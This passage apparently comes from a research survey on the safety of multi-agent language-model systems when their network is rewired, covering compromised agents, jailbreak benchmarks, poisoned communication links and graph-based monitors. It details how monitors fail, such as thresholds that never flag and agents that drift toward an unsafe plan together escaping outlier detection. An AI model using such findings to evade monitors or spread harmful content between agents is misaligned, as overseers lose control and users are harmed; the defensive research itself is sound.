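Adding an edge from agent 1 to agent 3 changes the last line to m₃ = g₃(q, m₁, m₂; θ₃). Agent 3's objective still depends on the same three sets of weights, but agent 1 now influences it both directly and through agent 2. In the original chain, agent 2 might have removed a harmful passage before agent 3 could read it. With the new edge, agent 3 reads agent 1's message unedited, and may see such a passage for the first time.

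If the new edge replaces the one from agent 2, θ₂ drops out of agent 3's objective, and what agent 3 learned about agent 2's messages becomes useless. If agent 3 can send messages back to agent 1, then after a few rounds every agent's objective depends on every agent's weights.

Agents' prompts also depend on the network's topology. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of agent system design, describes a method that tunes each agent's prompt, chooses a topology, and then tunes the prompts again for that topology.

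A test on the training network can miss how much agents depend on each other. As a made-up example, suppose agent 1 in a four-agent chain is compromised. In one team, agent 2 blocks 90% of harmful messages, while agents 3 and 4 rarely saw any in training and block none. In another team, agents 2, 3 and 4 each block half of the harmful messages that reach them. An operator then rewires the system so that agent 1 sends its message straight to agent 4, which writes the final answer.

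| | Harmful content gets through the chain | Harmful content gets through after rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| Only agent 2 checks | 10% | 100% |
| Every agent checks | 12.5% | 50% |

A team that relies on a division of labor looks slightly safer than one whose agents share a general habit, but it loses that apparent advantage when someone rewires the network.

### How closely agents adapt to their teammates

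On reasoning tasks, agents can depend heavily on the messages they trained with. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied teams whose agents take turns writing into one shared text and are trained one at a time. Updating one agent changes the text the others read. If the researchers reuse rollouts from before the updates, the i-th agent trains on text that is i − 1 updates out of date.

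Suppose each update changes an agent's behavior by at most δ, measured by how far its word probabilities move. The mismatch for the i-th agent is then at most proportional to (i − 1)√δ. Summed over n agents, this limit is proportional to n(n − 1)/2 × √δ, which is 3√δ for three agents and 28√δ for eight, so it grows roughly with the square of the team's size. If the researchers collect new rollouts after every update, each agent contributes only about √δ, and the total grows in proportion to n.

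The experiments matched this closely. In teams of small Qwen3 models working on math problems, the measured mismatch grew as team size to the power 1.94 when the researchers reused old rollouts, and to the power 1.07 when they collected new ones and limited the size of each update. With eight agents, accuracy was 58.7% with the first method and 87.9% with the second.

These changes to teammates were small, and the graph stayed the same. Rewiring could easily change an agent's input more than any single update does, and no training rule limits how much.

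Xie, Liu and colleagues also tried replacing a teammate. They trained a team of three Qwen2.5 models, then swapped the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. The team's score on a set of competition math problems immediately fell by 18%, although the new model was stronger. Most of the drop disappeared when the researchers first aligned the new agent on 500 example inputs from the existing team.

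The team seems to have developed a division of labor that the new agent didn't fit into. But the new agent also came from a different generation of models, so part of the drop may only be due to differences in how it formatted messages. The quick repair is encouraging for anyone who has to rewire a trained team, though nobody has tested whether safety can be repaired in the same way.

### The same model in two networks

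Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed safety evidence because they put the same model, Qwen3-8B, into two four-agent networks, the solver–verifier–corrector–decider chain and the hierarchy of three analyzers and a synthesizer. Before any training, and with no agent compromised, both networks complied with harmful requests more often than the model did alone.

| Benchmark | One model | Chain | Hierarchy |
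|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 59.1% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 44.0% | 79.0% | 89.0% |
| HarmBench | 17.0% | 17.6% | 19.5% |

HarmBench scores barely changed because its classifier checks whether the final answer is harmful, while the other two benchmarks count any compliance as a failure. The networks attempted harmful requests much more often but were hardly more likely to produce harmful answers.

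The connections may not be the only reason the team refuses less often. The solver's instructions are to solve the question completely and commit to a specific answer, and the verifier's only job is to find errors. None of the roles, as the study describes them, includes deciding whether the team should answer at all. A single model with the solver's instructions might also refuse less often, but the study didn't include that comparison.

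An unsafe agent, which no longer refuses harmful requests, did far more damage in some positions than in others. This table shows attack success on HarmBench, still without any training.

| Unsafe agents in the chain | Attack success | Unsafe agents in the hierarchy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | None | 19.5% |
| Solver | 42.8% | Analyzer 1 | 27.0% |
| Verifier | 19.5% | Analyzer 2 | 22.6% |
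| Corrector | 20.8% | Analyzer 3 | 25.8% |
| Decider | 18.9% | Synthesizer | 52.8% |
| Verifier and corrector | 22.0% | All four | 73.0% |
| Verifier and decider | 25.2% | | |
| Verifier, corrector and decider | 40.9% | | |
| All four | 54.7% | | |

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little. The large differences show that an unsafe agent did the most damage in the first position of the chain and in the last position of the hierarchy, which is the synthesizer's. The synthesizer's role may explain why it was dangerous. It has to combine three analyses into a new answer, while the decider chooses among work that other agents have already done. Being last can't be the explanation, because the decider is also last and did almost no damage when it was unsafe.

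The solver's influence probably comes from its direct connections to later agents. The corrector receives the solver's answer along with the verifier's report, and the decider sees the earlier agents' work, so the network is not a strict chain.

With an unsafe solver, attack success rose from 29.6% with two agents to between 38% and 43% with three to six, and to 49.1% with seven. In a strict chain, adding agents should improve safety because each healthy agent might stop a harmful message. The extra checkers didn't help here, perhaps because all of them could read the solver's original answer.

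The unsafe agent's position affects what the other agents can learn. When the solver is unsafe, three healthy agents practice on harmful content from a teammate. If the synthesizer is unsafe instead, the harmful content first appears in the final answer, which no other agent reads. The analyzers can still learn to refuse the user's request, but they get no practice resisting harmful messages from other agents.

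### What coordinated training added

Chen and colleagues trained both networks on 380 harmful requests and 300 ordinary questions, with up to eight rollouts for each. On a harmful request, an agent's message counted as good if the message was harmless and the team's final answer was safe. On an ordinary question, it counted as good if it was not a refusal and the final answer was correct. *Evo-MARL*'s reward depended only on the final response.

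The researchers paired a good message, m⁺, with a bad one, m⁻, and minimized

f = −E[log σ(β (log[π(m⁺|c) / π₀(m⁺|c)] − log[π(m⁻|c) / π₀(m⁻|c)]))]

Here π is the probability that the agent being trained writes a message, π₀ is the same probability for the original model, β is a scaling constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the agent comes to favor m⁺ over m⁻ more strongly than the original model does.

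The context c contains the question and the messages from earlier agents, and it always comes from the successful rollout. Agents therefore train on messages that precede good outcomes in their own network. Rewiring the network could give them contexts that never appeared in training.

To coordinate the agents, the researchers used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard way to split one optimization problem among several computers. Each agent i keeps its own copy xᵢ of the trainable weights, and the method repeats three steps:

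1. Each agent trains its copy on its own role's examples, by minimizing fᵢ(xᵢ) + (ρ/2)‖xᵢ − (z − uᵢ)‖². The second term penalizes moving far from the shared weights z, after a correction uᵢ.
2. The agents compute new shared weights z, which are the average of xᵢ + uᵢ.
3. Each agent adds its remaining disagreement, xᵢ − z, to uᵢ.

The correction uᵢ accumulates over rounds, so if an agent's copy keeps differing from the average, the correction pulls it toward the average more and more strongly. The researchers compared this method with simpler ones, using an unsafe solver in the chain and an unsafe synthesizer in the hierarchy.

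| Training | HarmBench attack success, chain | HarmBench attack success, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 52.8% |
| Each agent separately | 41.5% | 34.6% |
| Averaging without the correction | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| Full ADMM | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| One central trainer with all the data | 25.8% | 25.2% |

Separate training achieved about 70% of ADMM's gain in the hierarchy but almost none of it in the chain. In the hierarchy, the unsafe agent writes the final answer, so teaching that one agent to refuse fixes much of the problem. It's less clear why separate training failed in the chain, since the unsafe solver was trained there too. The study doesn't report which agents' messages improved.

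The two successful methods both produce one set of added weights that every agent uses. This limits how far the agents can specialize, although the same weights can still produce different behavior under each agent's role instructions. Sharing weights is not enough to make the chain safe, because averaging without the correction also produces shared weights and left the chain almost as unsafe as before.

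Some of what the agents learned was probably just to refuse harmful requests. The researchers collected training messages under a stricter prompt, then trained the agents to write the same messages under their ordinary instructions. An agent can refuse a harmful request whoever its teammates are, so this part should carry over fairly well to a rewired network. The training also made the teams more cautious in general, raising the share of safe requests they refused from 6.4% to 10.4% in the chain with an unsafe solver, and from 8.4% to 13.6% in the hierarchy with an unsafe synthesizer.

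But a fixed amount of extra refusal doesn't easily explain the StrongReject results. After training, the hierarchy that started with an unsafe synthesizer complied with 44% of harmful requests, while the one that started with four safe agents still complied with 79%.

One possible reason is that training needs both good and bad messages for the same question, and an unsafe synthesizer supplies more bad ones. The chain's results don't fit this explanation, since it ended at 54% with an unsafe solver and 50% without one. Testing each team in the other network would show how much of this difference comes from the agents.

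### When the connections are trained instead

An agent can also become less safe when its own weights stay the same. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied agents that exchange internal numerical representations instead of text, which saves time and computation. A small trained network, called a link, converts the sender's representation into a form that the receiver can use:

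z = f_θ(h), y ~ p(· | q, z)

Here h is the sender's internal representation, z is what the link passes on, and y is the receiver's answer to the question q. Training changes only the link's weights θ.

The researchers trained links in three networks on 1,904 harmless math examples, using correct example answers in one version and rewards for the system's own answers in another. They measured compliance with harmful requests, averaged over four benchmarks.

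| Network | Text messages | Links trained on example answers | Links trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 | 7.9 |
| Chain of three | 3.2 | 31.7 | 19.6 |
| Two experts and a summarizer | 12.5 | 20.8 | 5.7 |

Harmless training on example answers made all three networks less safe, although no agent's weights changed. Each network used different models, so only the columns can be compared with each other.

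In the two-agent network, the receiver could still refuse. The probability that it began its answer with a refusal was 0.84 with text messages, 0.94 with an untrained link and 0.29 with the trained one. When the researchers forced it to begin with "Sorry", the compliance score fell from 31.1 to 1.6. The trained link seems to have steered the receiver toward answering, and the math examples never rewarded refusal.

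Huzaifa and colleagues also attacked the links, for example by training them on harmful answers, and then repaired them by rewarding correct answers to math problems and refusals of harmful requests. The repair lowered the compliance score from 70.3 to 4.8, averaged over three kinds of attack in three networks, again without changing the agents. The harmful requests used in the repair came from one of the four test benchmarks, but scores on the other three fell as well. Average math accuracy after repair was 67.4%, about the same as before the attacks.

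Repairing a link protects only the connection between those two agents. If an operator adds an edge, it needs a new link, which the earlier repair doesn't protect. One bad link can be enough to make the network unsafe. In the chain of three agents, retraining only the last link on harmful answers raised the compliance score to 70.0, slightly higher than the 67.0 from retraining both links.

Most agent systems exchange text and have no links to train, so this problem doesn't apply to them directly. But the results show that testing an agent alone, or in its old network, can miss a failure that a new input triggers.

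### What a trained pair learns

Two agents are the smallest network in which joint training can create a division of labor. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cooperate on safety. A conversation agent answers the user. If a feedback agent judges that the answer is unsafe or refuses a reasonable request, it suggests a change, and the conversation agent revises the answer once.

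The conversation agent earns 1 for an answer that is neither unsafe nor an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. In the first stage of training, the feedback agent's reward is

R = 0.65 × (improvement × correct label) + 0.25 × correct label + 0.1 × correct format

The improvement is the conversation agent's reward after the feedback minus its reward before. The feedback agent earns 1.0 if it correctly labels an answer as unsafe and its suggestion leads to a good revision, but only 0.35 if the label is right and the revision is no better. To earn the full reward, it has to write suggestions that this particular partner will act on. Only the feedback agent trains in this stage. In the second stage both agents train, and the feedback agent no longer earns a separate reward for a correct label.

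The researchers tested several partial versions, which help separate what each agent learned. The table shows averages over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

| System | Unsafe answers to attacks | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| One model, trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Untrained pair | 13.4% | 12.7% |
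| Untrained model with perfect labels, given as standard sentences | 7.0% | 16.6% |
| Pair, only the feedback agent trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| Pair, both trained | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Training the feedback agent alone produced most of the safety gain over the untrained pair. Training both agents mainly reduced unnecessary refusals, from 14.2% to 7.6%. A large part of the safety gain therefore didn't require the conversation agent to adapt, although the feedback agent may still have adapted to its partner.

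Accurate detection explains at most part of the result. The trained feedback agent labeled only about 70% of answers correctly on one set of attacks, yet it did better than the version with perfect labels, even when both were paired with an untrained conversation agent. The researchers attribute this to its detailed suggestions, which sometimes included the wording of an ideal answer.

An agent's ability to recognize unsafe answers would probably carry over to a larger network. Its ability to persuade a partner is less certain to transfer, because a different partner might need different suggestions or have instructions that conflict with them. Zhang and colleagues say their feedback agent is adapted to a specific conversation agent, and they leave feedback agents that work with any partner to future research.

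Joint training could even make the conversation agent easier to manipulate if an operator rewires the system so that a compromised agent sends the feedback. The conversation agent trained with a partner that was trying to help, and its instructions tell it to use any helpful suggestions, so it may have learned a habit of following them. The researchers didn't test this, since neither of their agents was compromised.

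### A general habit or a division of labor?

Outside safety, joint training seems to produce specialists. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained teams of agents on games, planning, coding and math, and found that reinforcement learning made the agents more specialized in their roles. On long planning tasks, the teams reached 96.0% to 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14% to 47% for a single agent trained with reinforcement learning.

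This can happen because of how they train the agents. An agent's prompt contains its role and the messages so far, so the researchers compare its response only with other responses to the same prompt, in the same role and turn. The agent therefore learns what works at that point in that workflow. Part of its reward also depends on its role. For example, a coder gets a higher reward when its program passes tests, while a tester gets a higher reward when its tests accept a correct program.

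For systems whose agents belong to different owners, *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) considers cooperation with unfamiliar partners a more pressing goal than joint training, which presumes a fixed team.

Language models may cope better with unfamiliar partners than traditional reinforcement learning agents, which usually do much worse with them than with copies of themselves. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested language models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams that combined one Grok 3 Mini with one or more o4-mini agents scored in between. But these models hadn't trained together on the game, so they had no shared habits for a new partner to disrupt. The result shows that language models can start out flexible, but joint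 training might reduce that flexibility.

Whether joint safety training fits agents to their network probably depends on the skill. Refusing a user's harmful request doesn't require a teammate, and much of Chen and colleagues' training seems to have taught that. I expect it to carry over to a rewired network better than skills like catching a teammate's mistakes, which an agent may never learn if another agent always catches them first.

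The unsafe agent's position could also affect what a team learns. Chen and colleagues always made the solver unsafe when they trained the compromised chain, so the other agents could have learned to distrust the first message in particular. Varying the unsafe agent's position during training might prevent that.

Putting a new unsafe agent in each position of the trained chain in turn would help distinguish the two readings. If the chain resists an unsafe solver but not an unsafe verifier or corrector, the agents learned a defense that fits the network they trained in. Another test would be to load the chain's weights into a single model. If that model refuses harmful requests more often than it did before joint training, the training taught it something that doesn't depend on teammates.

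## Do trained monitors keep working when the network is rewired?

The evidence in this section is about monitors, the separate models that flag unsafe agents or runs, not the agents themselves. It is still relevant because researchers have trained one type of monitor on each of several network shapes and tested it on all of them, which nobody appears to have done for trained agents. A monitor trained on random graphs worked well on chains, trees and stars, but monitors trained on those three shapes did little better than guessing on random graphs.

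### How a graph-based monitor works

Many of these monitors are graph neural networks, which let each node in a graph collect information from its neighbors. A separate text model first turns every message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The monitor attaches these embeddings to the agents and to the connections between them, then updates each agent's numbers. In simplified form, the update for agent j is

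h_j′ = combine(h_j, Σ_i α_ij ψ(h_i, e_ij))

Here h_j describes agent j, e_ij describes the connection from agent i to agent j, and ψ combines the sender's description with the connection's. The sum covers every agent that sends to j. The attention weights α_ij add up to 1 and set how much each sender counts. For example, if two senders have raw attention scores of 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. After two updates, h_j can include information from agents two steps away, and a final calculation turns h_j into a risk score between 0 and 1.

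The monitor runs the same learned calculation at every agent, so it can process a graph of any shape or size, but its scores won't necessarily stay accurate when the graph changes.

Researchers usually measure a monitor's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen unsafe case higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and 1 is perfect.

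### Early tests on several topologies

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced a monitor that scores the agents after each round and cuts the outgoing connections of those it flags. They trained it on runs of GPT-4o-mini agents in generated graphs with 20% to 100% of the possible connections, then tested it on four topologies. The table shows the share of GPT-4o-mini agents that gave wrong or malicious answers to commonsense questions when some agents had instructions to mislead the others.

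| Topology | Initial answers | After three rounds, no monitor | After three rounds, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 29.1% | 45.9% | 27.5% |
| Tree | 29.1% | 45.3% | 31.9% |
| Star | 29.1% | 48.8% | 29.1% |
| Random | 28.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |

In all four, the monitor kept the share close to where it started. A version trained on eight agents also worked on larger networks without retraining. After three rounds, it had lowered the share of misbehaving agents from 25.9% to 0% with 20 agents, from 50.8% to 11.5% with 65, and from 22.8% to 2.2% with 80.

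The monitor did worse when the agents and the attack changed together. With Claude 3.5 Haiku agents and attacks through tools, more agents misbehaved with the monitor than without it in all four topologies. In the chain, the share rose from 20.8% without the monitor to 29.2% with it. Because the monitor failed in every topology, the results suggest that topology wasn't the cause.

Two later monitors train only on normal runs, so they need no examples of attacks. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) flags agents whose messages differ most from everyone else's. XG-Guard, from *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also analyzes individual words. Its AUROC was between 0.87 and nearly 1.00 across six attack datasets and four topologies, and the researchers say that a single trained model handled all of them.

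The monitor in *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks messages before delivery. It uses a graph neural network to simulate how a message would affect the other agents, and compares the result with patterns from normal runs. If the difference is too large, it blocks the message or asks the sender to write a new one. The table shows the results for eight agents, averaged over four kinds of attack.

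| Monitor | Attack success, chain | Tree | Star | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 33.4% | 36.2% | 33.3% |
| G-Safeguard | 15.4% | 18.6% | 17.1% | 18.3% |
| BlindGuard | 18.9% | 18.9% | 21.0% | 22.4% |
| XG-Guard | 16.9% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 15.5% |
| SAIGuard | 5.1% | 5.2% | 4.6% | 6.6% |

Each monitor's result varied by less than four points across topologies. Attacks succeeded less often with SAIGuard than with XG-Guard in networks of 20, 50 and 80 agents.

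None of these tests measures carryover, because none compares two monitors on the same topology, one trained on that topology and the other on a different one. G-Safeguard was trained on graphs that varied a lot in density, so its success on a chain doesn't show how well a monitor trained only on stars would work on a chain.

### A full transfer matrix

*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for a monitor called FGLGuard. Its main purpose is to let several organizations train one monitor without showing each other their agents' messages. Each organization trains a copy on its own data and shares only the weight changes.

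The researchers had four agents carry out the same 2,000 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a set of agent safety tests, under each of four topologies. They trained one monitor per topology and tested every monitor on 400 held-out tasks from every topology. A separate safety model labeled each run as safe or unsafe. The monitor's score for a run was its risk score for the agent that gave the final answer.

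The last row of the matrix shows results for a G-Safeguard monitor trained on artificial tool attacks but not on these tasks. All figures are AUROC, so higher is better.

| Trained on | Tested on random | Tested on chain | Tested on tree | Tested on star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.704 | 0.849 | 0.804 | 0.840 |
| Chain | 0.559 | 0.874 | 0.848 | 0.865 |
| Tree | 0.596 | 0.847 | 0.860 | 0.861 |
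| Star | 0.569 | 0.874 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| Off-the-shelf monitor | 0.512 | 0.524 | 0.522 | 0.557 |

For a measure where higher is better, the carryover formula becomes

carryover from s to t = [M(s,t) − M(0,t)] / [M(t,t) − M(0,t)]

where M is the AUROC and M(0,t) is the off-the-shelf monitor's score on topology t. From random graphs to the chain, carryover is (0.849 − 0.524) / (0.874 − 0.524), or about 0.93. In the other direction, it is (0.559 − 0.512) / (0.704 − 0.512), or about 0.24.

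The other results follow the same pattern. Carryover from random graphs is 0.83 to the tree and 0.88 to the star. Carryover between any two of the fixed shapes (chain, tree and star) is at least 0.92, and the star-trained monitor did as well on chains as the chain-trained one. But carryover to random graphs is only 0.44 from the tree and 0.30 from the star.

The monitor trained on random graphs did modestly worse than one trained on the test topology itself, scoring 0.025 lower on the chain, 0.056 lower on the tree and 0.040 lower on the star. An operator who expects to rewire the system might accept that loss to avoid the much larger one from moving a monitor trained on a fixed topology to random graphs.

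### Why random graphs may be harder

Random graphs were the hardest topology even for the monitor trained on them, which scored 0.704 there and higher everywhere else. One likely reason is that they had so few connections. Each possible connection was present with a probability of about 0.2, so a graph of four agents had 2.4 connections on average. If the connections were independent, a given agent received no messages in about 51% of the graphs (0.8³).

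If the agent that writes the final answer receives no messages, the monitor has no senders to examine when it scores that agent. The final agent in a chain, tree or star normally has at least one sender, so monitors trained on those shapes would have had few training examples of isolated agents.

FGLGuard's results for different team sizes fit this explanation. On random graphs, its AUROC was 0.550 with three agents, between 0.693 and 0.775 with four to seven, and 0.784 with eight. Yu, Jiang and colleagues attribute the low score with three agents to graphs that had barely one connection and often isolated the final agent. By the same calculation as before, the chance that an agent receives no messages falls from 64% with three agents to 21% with eight. The researchers retrained the monitor for each team size, so unlike G-Safeguard's tests, these results don't show whether a monitor trained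 on small teams works on larger ones.

The advantage of training on random graphs could therefore come from their variety of shapes or from the isolated agents they contain. A researcher could test this by training a monitor on chains with some connections removed at random. If that monitor worked on random graphs, variety of shape would be a weaker reason to train either monitors or agents on random graphs.

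### How much the matrix can support

Every figure in the matrix comes from one training run with one random seed. FGLGuard averaged 0.726 over five seeds on random graphs, compared with 0.704 in the matrix, so the choice of seed can probably shift a score by about 0.02.

With only 400 test tasks, slightly under half of them unsafe, each AUROC also has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. The differences among the three fixed shapes are too small to rank them as training topologies. The drop on random graphs from 0.704 to 0.559 is much larger than this error. But the chain-trained monitor beat the off-the-shelf one on random graphs by only 0.047, about one standard error of the difference, so the true carryover from chain to random graphs could be zero.

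All the networks in the matrix had four agents, and none was a complete graph. A chain, a tree and a star of four agents are small, sparse graphs that may look alike to a monitor. Strong carryover among them doesn't show whether monitors would keep working in a dense network, where an agent might read dozens of messages per round.

### Changed content can matter more than changed shape

Yu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that changes in content, not graph shape, are the remaining barrier to transfer. Their results for the three fixed shapes support this, since moving a monitor between these shapes lowered its score by at most 0.027. By contrast, the off-the-shelf monitor scored 0.999 on the kind of tool attack it had trained on, but between 0.512 and 0.557 on the Agent-SafetyBench tasks. After retraining on those tasks, the same design reached 0.695 on random graphs.

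But their conclusion is too strong for random graphs. Even with the same tasks, monitors trained on fixed shapes scored 0.11 to 0.15 lower on random graphs than the monitor trained on random graphs.

Miao and colleagues changed the attack instead of the graph. They trained G-Safeguard on attacks that altered agents' instructions, then tested it on attacks that planted false records in agents' memories. Its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.64 in the four topologies, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 in their main test of the memory attack. G-Safeguard therefore kept only 21% to 30% of its advantage over chance, far less than carried over between the fixed shapes in FGLGuard's matrix. BlindGuard lost little or nothing under the same change of attack, but its AUROC was only 0.73 to 0.79.

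BlindGuard and XG-Guard did badly when there was no planted attacker. On the Agent-SafetyBench tasks, BlindGuard scored 0.474 on the chain, 0.488 on the tree and 0.517 on the star, while XG-Guard scored 0.439, 0.464 and 0.519. BlindGuard's risk score for an agent is

s_i = −(1/N) Σ_j sim(z_i, z_j)

where z_i is the monitor's description of agent i, N is the number of agents, and sim measures how similar two descriptions are. An agent scores high if it differs from the group. If all the agents drift toward the same unsafe plan, none of them stands out, whatever the topology. Steady results across four topologies with planted attackers therefore say little about a group that fails together.

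Rewiring also changes what the agents write, so the effect of the network's shape is hard to separate from the effect of the messages' content. Agents in a chain write different messages from agents in a star, even on the same task. A cleaner test would give the monitor the same messages with a different graph, which would show how much it relies on the connections themselves.

Another kind of monitor doesn't need to know which agents send messages to which. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a detector that measures how far each agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, are from their average in normal runs. Rewiring could still affect this detector, because changing what an agent reads could also change its normal activations.

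### A good ranking still needs a threshold

AUROC measures only whether unsafe cases score higher than safe ones. An operator also has to choose a threshold to act on the scores. If rewiring lowered every risk score by 0.3, the AUROC would stay the same, but a monitor that flags agents scoring above 0.6 might now flag none.

BlindGuard's results suggest that the best way to flag agents depends on the topology. In most tests, Miao and colleagues flagged the three agents with the highest scores, because they knew that exactly three were compromised. An operator wouldn't know this, so the researchers also tried flagging every agent that scored above 0.5. With this threshold, the share of misbehaving agents under the memory attack stayed at 7.0% in the chain and fell slightly in the tree, from 7.7% to 6.7%. But it rose from 9.3% to 15.7% in the star and from 8.7% to 15.0% in the random graph.

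FGLGuard had a similar problem when the content changed. Its threshold is set to catch as many unsafe runs as possible while limiting false alarms. When a monitor trained on other domains was deployed on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, the threshold reached its maximum of 1.0 and the monitor never flagged anything. A monitor trained on AgentDojo data had an AUROC of only 0.680 but cut attack success from 40.1% to 23.0%. The transfer matrix doesn't include thresholds, so a carryover of 0.93 in AUROC doesn't mean 93% of the protection carries over.

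The effect of flagging an agent also depends on the topology. Miao and colleagues examined one star run in which BlindGuard wrongly flagged the healthy hub. Cutting the hub's outgoing connections still contained the attack, because the outer agents had no other way to reach each other. The same mistake in a denser network could have left other routes open, so a low attack success rate in a star doesn't prove that the monitor flagged the right agents.

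### From monitors to agents

FGLGuard's matrix is a good reason to test trained agents in both directions and on at least one irregular graph. A developer who tested the chain-trained monitor only on trees and stars would have found carryover above 0.95 and missed its near failure on random graphs. Tests of trained agents that use only regular, fixed shapes could miss similar failures.

The carryover values themselves probably don't apply to agents. FGLGuard can use messages from across the graph, while an agent usually sees only the messages sent to it. FGLGuard is also small, with about 0.5 million weights, and was trained on 1,600 tasks to recognize unsafe runs. An agent starts from a language model that may already refuse many harmful requests, and that ability could survive rewiring better than what the monitor learned.

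Other differences could make carryover worse for agents. The matrix comes from scoring finished runs, so the monitor's mistakes didn't change any agent's messages. When a trained agent accepts harmful content, its reply becomes input for other agents, so one mistake can lead to more. Nobody has measured these effects, so carryover for trained agents could be higher or lower than for FGLGuard, and it may not have the same asymmetry.

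## What would training across many topologies require?

A developer who expects to rewire a system could vary the topology between rollouts during safety training. No published study appears to have done this with language-model agents and then tested them on held-out topologies. Any design therefore has to borrow methods from robotics and simulated games, where researchers have varied training environments for years.

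### Where the idea comes from

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained an image model in a simulator and used it to guide a real robot. Simulated images never quite match real ones, so the researchers gave simulated objects random, unrealistic textures. They hoped the real world would look to the model like "just another variation". The model located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters without training on any real images.

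In reinforcement learning, domain randomization usually means training for the best average result over many randomly varied environments. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually start with a simulator that is close to the real system, so that the random versions cover real conditions. For agents, this means the training topologies should include the kinds that operators build.

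Purely random wiring rarely produces a chain or a star. If a coin flip decides each two-way connection among eight agents, a chain comes up about once in 13,000 draws and a star about once in 34 million. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) described the same problem with mazes, where randomly placed blocks rarely form walls. It proposed automatic curriculum design, in which a program chooses training environments based on how well the agent is doing.

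### What should training minimize?

Let F(θ, G) be the loss of agents with weights θ on topology G, defined here as the attack success rate plus the share of harmless requests that the agents refuse. A developer could minimize the average loss over a distribution D of topologies, or the loss on the worst one:

average: E_{G∼D}[F(θ, G)]

worst case: max_G F(θ, G)

A low average can hide a disaster on a rare topology. Minimizing the worst case prevents that, but it ignores every topology except the hardest, which can push agents toward refusing everything. Dennis and colleagues recommend minimizing regret, which subtracts the loss that the best possible agents would have on the same topology:

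largest regret: max_G [F(θ, G) − min_θ′ F(θ′, G)]

In this invented example, a developer has to choose between agents that check each message and agents that refuse half of harmless requests but never do anything harmful. The figures are losses in percentage points.

| Agents | Chain | Star | Complete graph, most agents compromised | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
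| Check messages | 10 | 15 | 60 | 28 | 60 | 10 |
| Refuse often | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

A developer who minimizes the worst-case loss would choose the agents that refuse often, because they do slightly better on the hardest topology. Their poor results on the chain and the star don't affect that choice. A developer who minimizes regret would choose the agents that check messages. Even the better option loses 50 points on the hardest topology, so choosing the slightly worse one there adds little regret. Dennis and colleagues describe the same problem in mazes, where a program rewarded for making an agent fail has an incentive to make the goal unreachable.

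The loss has to count refusals under all three objectives. Otherwise, agents that refuse everything would have a loss of zero on every topology.

Regret is closely related to carryover. If agents trained on topology t are the best possible there, the regret of agents trained on s is R(s,t) − R(t,t), in failure rates, and

carryover from s to t = 1 − regret / [R(0,t) − R(t,t)]

If agents had no regret on any topology, their safety training would carry over fully to all of them. But measuring regret directly would require training specialists for every topology. Dennis and colleagues instead trained a second agent in the same mazes as the first and used the gap between their scores to estimate regret. Doing this with teams of language models would roughly double the training compute.

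### What later work found

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when training rarely exposes a bad habit. In one environment, a simulated mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. A mouse that always goes to that corner does well in most mazes, so training may never correct this habit.

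They proved that this can happen whenever α ≤ ε, where α is the share of training mazes that expose the habit and ε is how far the average reward may fall short of the best possible average when training stops. With rewards between 0 and 1, a habit that fails in 3% of mazes lowers the average by at most 0.03.

In two of the three environments, domain randomization failed unless about 10% of the training mazes exposed the habit. In the third, 1% was enough. Regret-based training usually worked even when such mazes were rarer, but in the most complex environment, one method that estimated regret from samples did worse than domain randomization.

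A similar habit for an agent in a network would be relying on later agents to catch its mistakes. To expose this habit, a cautious developer might, in at least 10% of rollouts, put each trained agent where no later agent checks its work, although the right share for language models could be quite different.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) reports a more basic problem with regret-based methods. The usual estimates of regret didn't identify the environments from which an agent could learn most, and methods based on them failed to beat domain randomization when four simulated robots had to navigate together. Choosing environments with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, worked better. This value is highest when the agent succeeds half the time.

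The same idea suits the group-based training that Pan and colleagues used in *Evo-MARL*, because agents learn nothing from a group of rollouts with equal rewards. If agents are safe 98% of the time in some configuration, all the rollouts in a group of eight will be safe 85% of the time. If they are safe 50% of the time, all eight will have the same result less than 1% of the time.

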